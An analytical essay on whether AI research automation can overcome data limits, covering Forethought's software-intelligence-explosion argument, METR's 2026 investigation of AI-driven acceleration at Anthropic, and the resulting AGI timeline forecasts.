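Forethought considers AI systems to match human researchers when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its people. The systems could still be much worse than people at learning from a few examples, because they would make up for it in speed, knowledge and numbers. AI companies can also observe all of the work involved, so if a system chose experiments badly, its developers could study the mistakes and build training tasks to correct them.

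Forethought calls the rapid improvement in premise 2 a software intelligence explosion. Forecasts of it extrapolate from past progress in getting the same ability from less computation and data, so they don't depend on larger training sets. Researchers need more computation to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same data.

Humans show that it is possible to learn efficiently from limited data. Forethought suggests several ways for a machine to achieve this, including better training from scratch, synthetic data, an entirely new kind of system, and in-context learning in which the model builds up a store of internal "thoughts" instead of words. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will be enough, partly because it is unclear how much more efficient such training has become. Patel doubts that it has improved much in recent years.

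Forethought supports premise 4 by arguing that learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both. The transformer was built for text and also handles images and sound. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it for abstract mathematics. Unlike evolution, AI companies could test whether a method transfers and revise it if it doesn't.

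These examples are encouraging, but they are all successes. EfficientZero V2 uses one algorithm for every Atari game, yet it did far better than people at some games and far worse at others, which shows that an algorithm can run on all tasks and still be efficient at only some of them.

If AI could learn efficiently, collecting the data would be fairly quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. A firm might refuse to share records that give it an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects many such firms to accept exclusive deals, in which the developer uses the firm's data to train a model that only that firm can use. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. At the firm with the cost workbook, the assistant would watch for three months,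 as the trainee did.

### Where Forethought expects data to run short

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A developer with many finished spreadsheets can increase quantity by collecting more of them, or improve quality by collecting better ones. But finished spreadsheets don't show how an analyst built them, so recordings of the analyst at work would add coverage.

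| Data needed | Before AI matches human researchers | Once AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more of the same | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Little effect |
| Quality: better examples of the same skills | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Harder to improve beyond the level of human experts |
| Coverage: examples of missing skills | May require data on most parts of AI research | New techniques arrive without examples |

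The lack of examples of new techniques creates what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". If AI systems invented a replacement for the transformer, they might understand it so much less than they understand the transformer that they would fall behind human researchers again. Writing teaching material for each new technique would slow progress, and so would using only techniques that require less teaching material.

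Data quality becomes a problem because developers have so far improved it mostly by filtering out bad examples and paying experts for good ones. Once a model is better than the experts, they can't teach it anything more by demonstration. The model would instead have to think for a long time to produce better work than usual, then train on the result. Forethought thinks this is feasible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces some data better than what people could demonstrate.

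Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the software explosion, and argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. For example, if three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, making each take 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 8 months. Each advance still takes less time than the one before.

This depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it grew, so that the first advance took the expected time, the second 1.5 times the expected time and the third 2.25 times, each would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that every new technique starts with no body of writing about it and that people have nothing to add at any stage after the first. But nobody has observed any of these stages.

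A shortage of computation might be a greater obstacle than a shortage of data. Some improvements help more in larger training runs, and Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion if computation grows slowly. The problem could be serious, because Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they measured to two changes of this kind. Forethought leaves it aside because it isn't a shortage of data, but even if data won't stop automated research, computation still could.

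### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the research. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An agent can therefore do all the engineering and still produce poor research, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

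Counting code can be misleading for the same reason. In a July note, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the code produced at Anthropic. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster, with other work now holding researchers up. If coding takes up half of a project, making it instantaneous only halves the project's duration. Alternatively, coding might have sped up much less, with each additional piece of code being more valuable.

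METR published a much more thorough investigation on 5 November, after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to staff and to results from unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, though METR expects the models to contribute more autonomously soon.

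A change in training methods could also make progress look faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models probably can't explain all of METR's result, because its comparison period began in March 2024 and so includes their first year.

METR also points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the overall improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gives these polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other problems.

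Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could also fit a steady pace with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models count against this reading, but readers can't check them.

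METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

Even with these doubts, the investigation is good evidence that AI systems can speed up AI research without learning as efficiently as people do. It is much weaker evidence that this research will lead to efficient learning, because better training data and more practice tasks can also raise benchmark scores. A more direct test would be to enter automated researchers in Slowrun, the contest that limits training text to 100 million tokens. Every entry gets a clear score, so the contest should suit them. If they couldn't reduce the need for data there, it would be harder to believe they could do it for a whole occupation.

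### What this means for forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts considerably after METR's investigation. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By August, the dates had become only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

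The November forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about the result of attributing 80% of METR's increase to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the version of their model with the fastest expected progress, the chance of a speedup this large by November had been less than 4%. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

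Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from keeping only the runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. They get a later date if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, because this makes automation look less explosive. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's own contribution could be from 1.24 to 2.6 times, which is a very wide range to base a forecast on. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

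| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI that can replace an office worker | Very likely by 2027, almost certain by 2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns on the job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers better than the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
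| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI that most of its panel agrees exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the last two rows. Being better than top experts at virtually everything is harder than meeting the Institute's standard, which allows some failures in every occupation. Yet Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach the harder target decades before the Institute's experts expect it to reach the easier one. The Institute's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists, which could add some delay, but hardly twenty years. The Institute surveyed its experts before METR's investigation, so some may have changed their minds since.

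A better explanation is that the forecasters disagree about automated research. For example, Kokotajlo replied to Patel in 2025, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Both men thought that models lacked a human-like way to learn on the job, but Kokotajlo expected AI to become superhuman at programming in early 2028 and then to speed up research so much that advances one might otherwise expect in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

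On this view, knowing what present models lack doesn't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks transformers can never reach AGI might still expect it by 2028, if transformers are good enough to find their replacement, while a person who thinks only data is missing might expect a much longer wait, because developers would have to record one occupation after another. If automated research stalls, the critics' forecasts depend on how long people take to find the missing algorithm, which Byrnes estimated at 5 to 25 years.

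Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they follow through, AGI could arrive later for reasons unrelated to how efficiently models learn.
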